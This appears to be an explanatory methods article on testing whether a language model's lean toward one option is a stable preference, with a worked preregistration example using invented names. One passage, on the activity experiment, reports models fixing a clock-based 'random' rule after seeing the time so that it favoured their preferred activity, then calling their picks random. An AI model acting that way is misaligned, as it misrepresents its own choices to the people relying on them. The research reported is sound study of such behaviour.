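Suppose a model picks Dovil in 70% of 1,000 trials with order and labels balanced. This is a large option effect, but it is a systematic preference only if it holds in other wordings and settings and predicts further choices. A researcher can check this by rewording the question, adding more options, letting the model decline, and trying a different task.

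### Rewording the question

If the model chooses Dovil more often under 18 of 20 wordings, the skew depends more on the names than on any one phrase. If it chooses Dovil more often under half of the wordings and Tamek more often under the other half, the 70% figure applies only to that mix of prompts.

A useful check is to include a wording that ought to change the answer. Jee and Shaw gave four large models film comparisons in four wordings, with 4,000 comparisons for each. In the fourth wording, they asked about a film's fit with an audience instead of its merit, which they expected to change the ranking. If the ranking stays the same under such a wording, the model's choices may not depend on the question.

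Reasoning can make a lean more stable. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight models for social bias with questions such as whether a school should hire Mary or James as a maths teacher. They tried 54 versions of the prompt on some of the models. When the models reasoned step by step, their leans were stronger and varied less between versions. A lean that holds up when the prompt is reworded with reasoning on may be weaker and less stable with reasoning off.

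### Adding more options

A single choice between two names can't contradict itself, so testing for consistency takes at least three names. Suppose a model picks Dovil over Tamek, Tamek over Kessum, and Kessum over Dovil. No ranking of the three names fits these choices. Researchers call this a cycle, and they call choices without cycles transitive.

Three coin tosses have eight possible outcomes, and only two of them are cycles, so a model that chooses at random still looks consistent on 75% of triples. Larger sets of names are more demanding. The chance that coin tosses between every pair of $n$ names fit some ranking is

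$$\frac{n!}{2^{n(n-1)/2}}$$

If a fair coin decided every pair, the choices would form a consistent ranking, with no cycles, 37.5% of the time for four names, 12% for five and only 0.24% for seven. Jee and Shaw used a similar baseline when they compared the share of film triples that formed cycles with the share fair coins would produce. They also compared it with the share in choices simulated from each model's estimated film strengths.

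Position effects can make a model's choices look like either random noise or a consistent preference. If the order of each pair is random, a model that always picks the first option chooses at random between the names, and a quarter of its triples are cycles. But if the pairs always follow the order of one list, the same model produces a perfect ranking, and reversing every pair reverses that ranking.

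Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, such as one of loyalty or one of fairness. They tested all 21 pairs of seven kinds of violation at six levels of severity. They read the answer probabilities directly, with reasoning off, and analysed the two orders of the options separately, which gave 60 sets of 21 choices.

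In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable choices fitted a single ranking, far more than coin tosses would produce. The other 24 sets each had at least one cycle. Only 8 sets both fitted a ranking and had a probability of at least 90% for every choice, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2. Reversing the order of the pairs changed the ranking or the cycles in 26 of 30 cases.

Averaging hid most of this. When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. These average rankings matched none of the individual sets, so the researchers call them an artefact. A researcher can still remove position effects without mixing different violations by averaging only the two orders of each set.

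Blumer and colleagues measured consistency across a list of options. They drew each comparison as an arrow from winner to loser, then lined up the options so that as few arrows as possible pointed backwards. The share that still pointed backwards measures the inconsistency. When they decided each comparison by majority vote across their 50 wordings, the share was 17% for numbers, 9% for cities and 7% for names. Single wordings usually gave 10% to 28% for names, and from 0.2% to about a third for numbers. These figures come from an older dataset, in which they compared every possible pair and used names that a language model had generated.

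Position effects explain part of the inconsistency. If a model changes its answer when the order changes, the two arrows for that pair point in opposite directions, so one must be backwards. If half the pairs flip under a given wording, that wording's inconsistency score will be at least 25%, however well the model otherwise ranks the options.

The 0.2% came from asking which number the model would put first. Following counting order would by itself produce a nearly perfect ranking, so passing this test shows that some rule fits the choices but not that the rule is a preference. If cycles are still frequent after balancing the order in which the options are presented, the model has no single stable ranking, although it may still reliably pick Dovil over Tamek.

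### Letting the model decline

Forcing a choice can hide indifference, so a researcher can add an answer such as "no preference". If the model still picks the favored option in most trials, the skew doesn't depend on the forced choice. If the model nearly always declines to choose, the skew shows only which option it tends to pick when it has to.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, they put first. The models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", and each model gave these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

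The researchers then compared each model's ranking of 16 values, based on abstract questions, with the values that won in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. When they forced a choice in both the questions and the dilemmas, the correlation varied widely and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. That model's correlation rose to about 0.7 when they allowed neutral answers only in the abstract questions. When they allowed neutral answers in both, the correlation was near zero or negative for many models.

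Leaving neutral answers out of the rankings affected the two parts differently, which explains why the results seem contradictory. In the abstract questions, it removed weak preferences and kept strong ones, which better predicted the choices in the dilemmas. In the dilemmas, so many answers were neutral that too few choices remained for a reliable ranking. The drop to zero is therefore weak evidence that models' choices conflict with their stated values. The rise to 0.7 is better evidence that preferences a model volunteers carry over to other questions, at least when those questions force a choice.

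A neutral answer doesn't prove indifference, because companies train models to be cautious about sensitive subjects. Marcuzzi and colleagues added "Prefer not to answer" as an option in their tests. On BBQ, a set of ambiguous questions about stereotypes, their ten main models declined 80% to 99.7% of the time. On another test, about which group should get an advantage, Llama 3.1 70B declined 92% of the time. Its remaining answers split about 66 to 34, compared with when it had to choose, where the split was 89 to 11 in favour of women.

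Marcuzzi and colleagues describe the neutral option's effect on the remaining choices as marginal, but their BBQ results don't support this. The gap between the two groups shrank by more than five percentage points for nine of the ten models. The neutral answer was always the third option, labelled C, so its position or label may have changed how often the models chose it.

### Predicting choices in another task

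A preference should also predict choices in a task that looks different. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Value Leakage* with 100 activities for a weekend in Los Angeles, from hiking to hunting. They asked each model to rate every activity from 0 to 100, four times with each of five wordings. In new conversations, they showed the model 10,000 random pairs of activities and asked it to pick one from each pair "completely at random" for a group of friends who couldn't agree. Random picks would be unrelated to the ratings.

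Across activities, the correlation between average rating and how often GPT-5.5 picked the activity was 0.82 without tools. It fell to 0.53 when the model could read a clock that gave the time to a millionth of a second, and to 0.14 when it had a coin-flip tool.

The model could have used the clock to choose fairly by first deciding that an even last digit meant the first activity, and then checking the time. GPT-5.5 used the clock in every trial but often chose the rule after checking the time, so it could interpret any time in favour of the activity it had rated higher. Claude Opus 4.7 did the same when choosing between a climb of Mount Baldy (which it had rated 73) and a nightclub (20.5). It picked the climb in two trials by changing the rule between them. A coin leaves less room for this because people usually take heads to mean the first option.

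The correlation measures how closely the picks followed the ratings, but not how uneven the picks were. With 100 activities, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.14 correlation runs from about −0.06 to 0.33, so the coin may have removed the link completely.

Betley and colleagues discuss another explanation, that the preference ratings might reflect what a model thinks is best for the user. The model would then be trying to help rather than following a preference of its own. The researchers collected separate ratings of how good each activity would be for the user, and the preference ratings usually explained the models' picks better. Some controversial activities had high user-welfare ratings but low preference ratings, and the models seldom picked them. However, the two sets of ratings were too closely related to rule out this explanation.

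Under either explanation, the ratings predicted choices in a task that told the model to ignore its preferences, which a quirk of one prompt format wouldn't explain. A lack of bias in this test is harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed none at maximum reasoning effort, but they may have had preferences and followed the instruction to ignore them.

### When a model says its choice was random

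In the activity experiment, the models' answers rarely mentioned a preference and usually described the pick as random. Marcuzzi and colleagues found the same problem with social bias. They asked questions with the options in both orders, took the cases where both answers contained words that suggested a random choice, and counted how often the model picked the same option both times. Fair random picks would match half the time, and picks based only on position would never match. Across ten models and five tests, the match rate was above 55% in 45 of the 50 combinations and below 45% in the other five.

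Searching for keywords is crude, because an answer can contain such a word without claiming to be random. The researchers therefore also told the models to answer at random. On StereoSet, a test of stereotypes, this reduced the gap between the two options only from 61 to 59 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B, but from 65 to 3 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. As with requested coin flips, a tally of the model's choices is better evidence than its description of them.

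### Comparing separate conversations with one long one

*B-score* proposes a way to distinguish a real preference from an answer that a model simply gives too often. The researcher asks a question in 30 separate conversations, and then 30 times in one conversation, where the model can see its earlier answers. The score for an answer $a$ is the difference between its two shares:

$$B(a) = P_{\text{separate}}(a) - P_{\text{one conversation}}(a)$$

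When asked for a random digit, GPT-4o answered 7 in 70% of separate conversations but only about 10% of the time within one conversation. The score is the difference between these rates, about 0.6. The idea is that when a model's earlier answers are in the conversation, it will correct its overuse of 7 but will keep giving an answer it really prefers.

The results partly fit this idea. On average, the share of GPT-4o's most common answer fell from 77% to 29% when the question asked for a random choice, but only from 89% to 68% when it asked for an opinion. Across eight models, the average scores for the most common answers were 0.41 for random choices and 0.27 for opinions. These models, which include Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, are several generations old, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

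A model scores 0 whether it picks Dovil 90% of the time in both settings or 50% of the time in both, so the researcher has to report both shares as well as the difference. Even 90% in both settings doesn't prove a preference, since a model may repeat an answer just because it has already given it.

High scores are ambiguous too, because a drop to 50% may only reflect a habit of balancing answers, like Gemma 4's in Foster's experiment. A score of 0.2 could also easily be due to chance. If both true shares are 50% and the answers are independent, the difference between the shares in two sets of 30 answers has a standard deviation of 13 percentage points.

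### The case for stable preferences

*Utility Engineering* is the starting point for the claim that models have stable preferences. From the models' choices between states of the world, Mazeika and colleagues estimated an average utility $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each state:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If one set of utilities fits the choices well, the model behaves as if it had a single ranking with some noise. Larger models were more decisive and had fewer cycles. In the largest models, less than 1% of the sampled triples were cycles, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses.

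One objection is that these models only stated preferences, and their answers had no consequences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore required 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose. The models picked between a shorter and a longer version of a task, between two questions to answer, and between two pieces of professional work.

Models picked the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This held for outputs of the same length, so avoiding long answers can't be the whole explanation. Nearly every model also favoured questions designed to produce the kind of text that models write when they can write anything. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite kinds of question typically corresponded to a 97% chance of picking the favourite.

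As in *Utility Engineering*, more capable models had fewer cycles. The correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67 for the questions. But Wang and colleagues counted cycles in the raw choices, where position effects can create them. Without the models that had the strongest position effects, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions and −0.25 for the professional tasks, where it was no longer significant. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all models, because choices that depend on position are incoherent whatever the cause. The filtered results are more useful for finding out whether a model favours particular options.

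*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found few cycles, with transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1.000. But adding a third option that was strictly worse than one of the original two changed the odds between those two, which wouldn't happen if each option had a fixed utility.

### The case that forced choice creates them

The high rates of neutral answers in *Mind the Gap* suggest that many forced choices don't reflect a preference the model would express if it could answer neutrally. Other critics accept forced choice as a method but dispute that its results are consistent with each other.

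Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took statements from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, leaving 100 of these "ladders" after they removed unclear cases. Models compared each version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. As a statement becomes more desirable, its win rate against the same alternative should never fall. Across 16 model configurations, this held for 59.5% of the win-rate curves on average. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, at 80.1%. The models could identify the better version, picking it 97% of the time when they compared two versions directly.

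The choices were still quite predictable. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a simple formula to 80% of the comparisons and tested it on the rest. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder statement and one in which it didn't, the formula gave the first a higher probability 91.8% of the time. When they shuffled the levels of the ladder, that figure fell to 66.4%.

The ladder test is very strict because a single drop in win rate fails the whole curve, and one changed answer out of 20 can lower the rate from 50% to 45%. A model with a constant 50% chance at every level would nearly always fail because of sampling noise, although testing at temperature zero reduces this problem. Even so, the results are evidence against a simple link between size and consistency. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 Mini kept the order in 74.3% of curves, while the larger GPT-5.4 kept it in only 58.6%.

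Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that a model may switch between several consistent rankings. Suppose it uses each of these a third of the time:

- Dovil, Tamek, Kessum
- Tamek, Kessum, Dovil
- Kessum, Dovil, Tamek

Each answer can follow a consistent ranking even when the totals form a cycle, in which Dovil beats Tamek, Tamek beats Kessum, and Kessum beats Dovil, each two-thirds of the time.

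Chawla and colleagues tested whether a single noisy ranking could explain a model's choices, using a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. Suppose each option has a fixed score and the same kind of random noise. If Dovil beats Tamek 60% of the time and Tamek beats Kessum 70% of the time, Dovil must beat Kessum at least 70% of the time. Across seven open-weight models and four tasks, violations of this condition were too large for a single noisy ranking to explain in nearly every case. The violations remained when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking.

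This doesn't refute *Utility Engineering*, because Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome its own spread. Suppose Dovil, Tamek and Kessum have average utilities of 1, 0 and −0.5, and spreads of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. Dovil beats Tamek 92% of the time but Kessum only 69% of the time, which violates the condition even though there is only one ranking. Such a ranking can't produce a true cycle, but Chawla and colleagues report at least one. In a dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, gpt-oss-20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

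Having several rankings also doesn't necessarily mean having several sets of values. The violations appeared even when the models judged which of two US cities had more people, a question with one correct ranking. The best fit for OLMo 3 7B had the equivalent of about 4.9 equally common rankings for city populations, but only 2.4 for moral dilemmas. Chawla and colleagues say only that models behave as if they had several rankings.

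### Why the two sides get different answers

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies use different standards.

| Study | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | A triple of options contains no cycle | Over 99% of triples in the largest models |
| Wasson and colleagues | All 21 choices among seven options fit one ranking | 36 of 60 sets |
| Ajayi and colleagues | A win rate never falls as a statement improves | 59.5% of curves |
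| Ajayi and colleagues | The general trend predicts new choices | 91.8%, or 66.4% with shuffled levels |
| Mahajan and colleagues | The model states a preference when it could stay neutral | 0% to 51.8% of answers, depending on the model |

A model can easily pass the first test and fail the second. A set of seven options contains 35 triples, so if 1% of triples are cycles, the chance that the set contains no cycle is about $0.99^{35}$, or 70%. The model would therefore fail on almost a third of such sets. This treats the triples as independent, which is only roughly true.

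Mazeika et al. and Wang et al. mainly show that a ranking summarises most of a model's choices. Their critics show that models often depart from the ranking, or wouldn't express it if they could decline to choose. A good summary is enough for a developer who wants to predict thousands of tie-breaks, but someone who relies on the model for one important decision also needs to know how often the model departs from the ranking.

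### What choices can't show about inner states

A short computer program that always picks the name that comes first alphabetically would pass all four checks, but nobody would conclude that it likes the names it picks. It would pick Dovil over Tamek in every wording, never produce a cycle, never decline, and make the same choice in any other task.

A skew that passes the checks shows a stable tendency to choose in a certain way. Wang and colleagues use the word "preference" only in this sense and take no position on whether models have subjective experience. Wasson and colleagues similarly note that a model could rank moral violations consistently through a process that has nothing to do with morality.

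A model's choices also don't show why it made them. In the activity experiment, a model would have made nearly the same picks whether it was trying to help the user or following a preference of its own. Asking the model doesn't settle this, because models often described their picks as random when they weren't. Marcuzzi and colleagues, whose tests were also purely behavioural, suggest studying the models' internal representations. This could show how a model arrives at a choice, but whether it experiences anything when it chooses is a separate question.

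## A complete test worked through with numbers

Suppose a researcher wants to study whether language models favour local suppliers, and needs two neutral supplier names. Before using Dovil and Tamek, the researcher checks whether the model favours either name. The researcher will vary the prompts in the later study, so the check has to cover many ways of asking. The researcher, the model and all the results for the two names are invented.

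### The prompt and the plan

Each trial sends a prompt like this one in a new conversation:

```
Which of these two names would you choose?
The two names are: Dovil | Tamek
Reply with the chosen name only.
```

The layout is close to the one Blumer and colleagues used. The first line has 40 versions, and the names swap places in half of the trials. Blumer and colleagues got their 50 questions by asking a model for ten paraphrases at a time, showing it the earlier ones to avoid repeats. The researcher does the same, then removes any question that asks for something other than a choice, such as which name to put first. Because the rest of the prompt stays fixed, the result will apply to different questions but not to different layouts.

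The researcher registers this plan before the first trial:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the model favour Dovil or Tamek, on average over ways of asking it to choose? |
| Model | Exact version, default reasoning effort, one provider, no cached replies, limit of 20,000 tokens per reply |
| Trials | 40 wordings × 2 orders × 10 new conversations = 800, in random sequence, with no labels |
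| Measure | Dovil's share in each order, averaged to give one figure per wording |
| Test | Two-sided t-test of the 40 figures against 50%, at the 5% level |
| Band | Too small to matter if the whole 90% interval is between 45% and 55%; large enough to matter if the whole 95% interval is outside; otherwise undecided |
| Second measure | Share of answers that go to the first name shown, with a 95% interval |
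| Valid answer | A reply that contains exactly one of the two names |
| Invalid answer | Retry once with the same settings, then record as invalid and leave out of the shares; draw no conclusion if more than 16 of the 800 stay invalid |
| Earlier trials | Five wordings tried on a different pair; none with Dovil and Tamek |
| Follow-up | If undecided, one test with new wordings; if the skew is large enough to matter, tests with new names |

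The limit of 16 invalid answers, or 2%, is realistic for most models. In the records that Crow Tech published for Alonso's study of word pairs, 40 of the 42 models together failed on only 66 of their 48,000 trials. Even if all 16 missing answers had gone to the same name, Dovil's share would change by only about one percentage point.

The token limit is high to accommodate models that reason at length. Alonso retried failed calls with higher limits and got valid answers from 465 of 1,262 attempts at 3,000 tokens and 886 of 1,043 at 20,000. Starting with the high limit keeps the conditions the same for every trial.

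Alonso's 50,400 trials cost about $29, so 800 trials at the same rate would cost less than 50 cents. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that low cost makes registering a plan more necessary, because researchers can easily try many versions and report one. Vaccaro is replying to some economists who argue that registration has little benefit when an experiment is this cheap. To demonstrate the risk, Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis, the results ranged from a reversed effect to one stronger than people usually show. Vaccaro therefore provides a template in which researchers disclose their earlier trials as well as the final prompt.

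The weakness of this plan is its small number of wordings. If the standard deviation across wordings is 15 points, 40 wordings give an 80% chance of detecting a bias when the true share is about 57%. But if the model chooses each option exactly half the time, there is only about a one-in-three chance of showing that any skew is too small to matter.

Here are three results the researcher might get:

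| Invented outcome | Dovil's share | Standard deviation across wordings | Standard error | 90% interval | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 51% | 12 points | 1.9 points | 47.8% to 54.2% | 47.2% to 54.8% | 0.60 |
| Second | 54% | 16 points | 2.5 points | 49.7% to 58.3% | 48.9% to 59.1% | 0.12 |
| Third | 71% | 15 points | 2.4 points | 67.0% to 75.0% | 66.2% to 75.8% | below 0.001 |

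With 40 wordings, the 95% interval extends 2.02 standard errors on either side, so for the first outcome it is 51 ± 2.02 × 1.9.

### First outcome: position matters, the names hardly do

In the first invented outcome, the model picks the first name shown in 68% of its answers. It picks Dovil 276 times out of 400 (69%) when Dovil comes first and 132 times out of 400 (33%) when Tamek comes first. The share of answers that pick the first name has a standard deviation of 14 points across wordings, which gives a 95% interval of 63.5% to 72.5%. The position effect is clear because the whole interval is above 50%.

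Dovil's overall share is 51%. The 90% interval fits inside the band, so under the plan any skew towards a name counts as too small to matter. The 95% interval fits too, which the plan didn't require. To check that the position effect isn't hiding an option effect, the researcher also averages the log-odds for the two orders. This gives a share of 51.1%, almost the same as the plain average.

The researcher can write:

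The model chose the first name shown in 68% of its answers. Averaged over both orders and 40 wordings, it chose Dovil 51% of the time (95% interval 47.2% to 54.8%), so any lean towards either name is smaller than 5 points, the minimum we had set for a lean to matter.

It would be tempting to write this instead:

> The model has no preference between the names and chooses at random.

The interval includes leans of more than 4 points, so we can't conclude that the model has no preference. The choices aren't random either, since someone who knew the order of the options could predict 68% of them. Such a large position effect is unsurprising when the names matter so little. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that position bias was concentrated in choices between options of similar value.

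The researcher can use the two names in the later study but has to balance their order. If Dovil had come first in all 800 trials, its share would have been about 69%, which looks almost the same as the third outcome.

### Second outcome: the test doesn't settle the question

In the second invented outcome, Dovil wins 432 of 800 answers, or 54%. An exact binomial test on the 800 answers gives a p-value of 0.026, which would be significant at the 5% level. The planned test, which counts each wording once, gives 0.12. The p-values differ because the results vary more between wordings than sampling noise would explain, so the 800 answers carry only as much information as about 390 independent ones.

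These data support a modest report:

The model chose Dovil in 54% of its answers (95% interval 48.9% to 59.1%). The data are compatible with an even split and with a lean of up to 9 points towards Dovil, so we can't say whether the model favours Dovil across wordings.

The tempting sentence uses the other test:

> The model significantly favours Dovil (p = 0.026).

The binomial test's smaller p-value is evidence only about these 40 questions, but the researcher planned to make a claim about questions of this kind in general. Switching to that test after seeing both results would also defeat the purpose of choosing a test in advance.

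The opposite mistake is to write that the model's choices "did not differ" between the names. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles that discussed a non-significant result. They accepted "we did not find a difference" but counted "there was no difference" and "the groups were similar" as mistakes. They estimate that 81% of such articles treat the result as showing no effect, and that only about 5% discuss in any detail that the study may have missed a real effect. Two coders initially agreed on whether a statement was a mistake only 79% of the time. None of the articles had stated the smallest effect that would matter, so none could make the kind of claim that the first outcome supports.

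The lean counts as too small to matter only if the whole interval is inside the band. The estimate of 54% is inside, but the interval extends past 55%, so we can't conclude that the lean is too small to matter either. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter by Lakens, has a similar example, in which two groups of 15 people differ by 0.32 points on a mood scale. Differences of up to 0.5 count as too small to matter, but the 90% interval extends to 0.99, so the result is inconclusive. More data can settle such a result. With 200 people per group and the same averages, the difference is statistically significant but too small to matter.

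### A follow-up with more wordings

Lin advises basing the sample size on the number of independent units, such as distinct prompts. If the standard deviation stays at 16 points, the number of wordings needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true share of 54% is about

$$\left(\frac{(1.96+0.842)\times 16}{4}\right)^2 \approx 126$$

The researcher rounds this up to 130 new wordings, again with both orders and 10 answers per order, for a total of 2,600 answers. This reduces the standard error from 2.5 to 1.4 points. Collecting 2,600 answers on the original 40 wordings would reduce it only to about 2.1, because the results would still vary from one wording to another.

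Writing 130 different questions is harder than paying for the model calls. Paraphrases from a single model may all resemble each other, so the researcher should collect them from several models and people and remove near-duplicates before running the test.

If the true share is 50%, this follow-up has about a 94% chance of showing that any skew is too small to matter. A true share of 54% is only one point from the edge of the band, so showing that it is inside would take about 1,600 wordings. The researcher should therefore accept in advance that the follow-up may show a lean without showing whether it matters.

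The follow-up needs its own registered plan and should analyse only the new answers. The report should give both results, because a model with no lean has up to a 10% chance of producing at least one significant result in two tests at the 5% level. The plan allows only one follow-up, so the researcher can't keep adding wordings until the result is significant. Until the follow-up is done, the names aren't safe to use as neutral.

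### Third outcome: the model favours Dovil over Tamek

In the third invented outcome, Dovil wins 568 of 800 answers, or 71%. It wins 79% when it comes first and 63% when it comes second, so it wins in both orders. The lower end of the 95% interval is 66.2%, far above the top of the band. The model therefore has an option effect for this pair that is large enough to matter.

The supported sentence names the pair and the conditions:

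Across 40 wordings, each with the names in both orders, the model chose Dovil over Tamek in 71% of its answers (95% interval 66.2% to 75.8%). That is 21 points above an even split, and we had decided that a lean of up to 5 points was too small to matter.

A more interesting sentence would be:

> The model prefers names that resemble familiar words, such as "devil".

The test used 40 wordings but only one pair of names, so it can't show which feature of the names mattered. The *v* in Dovil is another possible cause. In the study by Blumer and colleagues, models chose the first name with the larger share of rare letters (defined as Q, X and V) in 68% to 97% of comparisons, depending on the model. But only about 12 pairs of first names differed in this way. About 28 pairs of city names did, and for those the rate was only 54% to 59%.

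The result also doesn't show whether the model is drawn to Dovil or avoids Tamek. To find out, the researcher would need to run tests with new names. Without knowing the reason, the researcher could still drop this pair and test another, or keep both names and assign them to the suppliers at random.

### A follow-up with new names

The first step is to generate 40 new names, matched to Dovil and Tamek in length and syllable count, and pair each with Dovil and with Tamek. If Dovil's appeal explains the whole lean, Dovil should win about 71% of its comparisons with the new names and Tamek about 50%. If avoidance of Tamek explains the whole lean, Dovil should win about 50% and Tamek about 29%. These figures assume that, on average, the model neither favours nor avoids the new names.

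The next step is to test the two possible causes separately, with 60 new pairs for each:

- For the letter *v*, one name has a *v* where the other has a different consonant, such as Luvek and Lunek. Since *v* comes late in the alphabet, half of the pairs need a later letter in the other name, as in Luvek and Luwek. Otherwise the name with a *v* would nearly always come second alphabetically.
- For resemblance to a word, one name is a single letter away from an ordinary word and the other isn't, such as Gardem and Gurdim. Neither name contains a *v*.

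A regression on ordinary pairs would be easier to run because the names wouldn't have to be matched so closely. But when Blumer and colleagues used their regression to predict win rates for first names that differed in only one feature, its predictions were off by 7.8 percentage points on average. That is accurate enough to suggest which features to test, but not to confirm an effect of about 10 points.

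The unit of analysis is now the pair. Each pair gets 10 wordings drawn at random from the original 40, with one answer per wording in each order, which makes 1,200 answers for each possible cause. There are two tests, so each uses a 2.5% significance level. If the standard deviation across pairs is 25 percentage points, which is only a guess, each test has just under an 80% chance of detecting a true average of 60%.

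Kaplan (2026) used new material in the same way in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven kinds of behaviour, such as accepting human oversight, and found that two changed most clearly after fine-tuning. Kaplan then wrote new questions for those two and reported only the results from the new questions. Kaplan counted the six paraphrases of each question as one observation, because answers to them are correlated.

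If names with a *v* win about 60% of the time and names that resemble words win about half the time, the *v* is a likely reason for Dovil's lead. If neither feature makes a difference, the researcher can still report that the model favours Dovil over Tamek, but has no evidence that the preference extends to other names.
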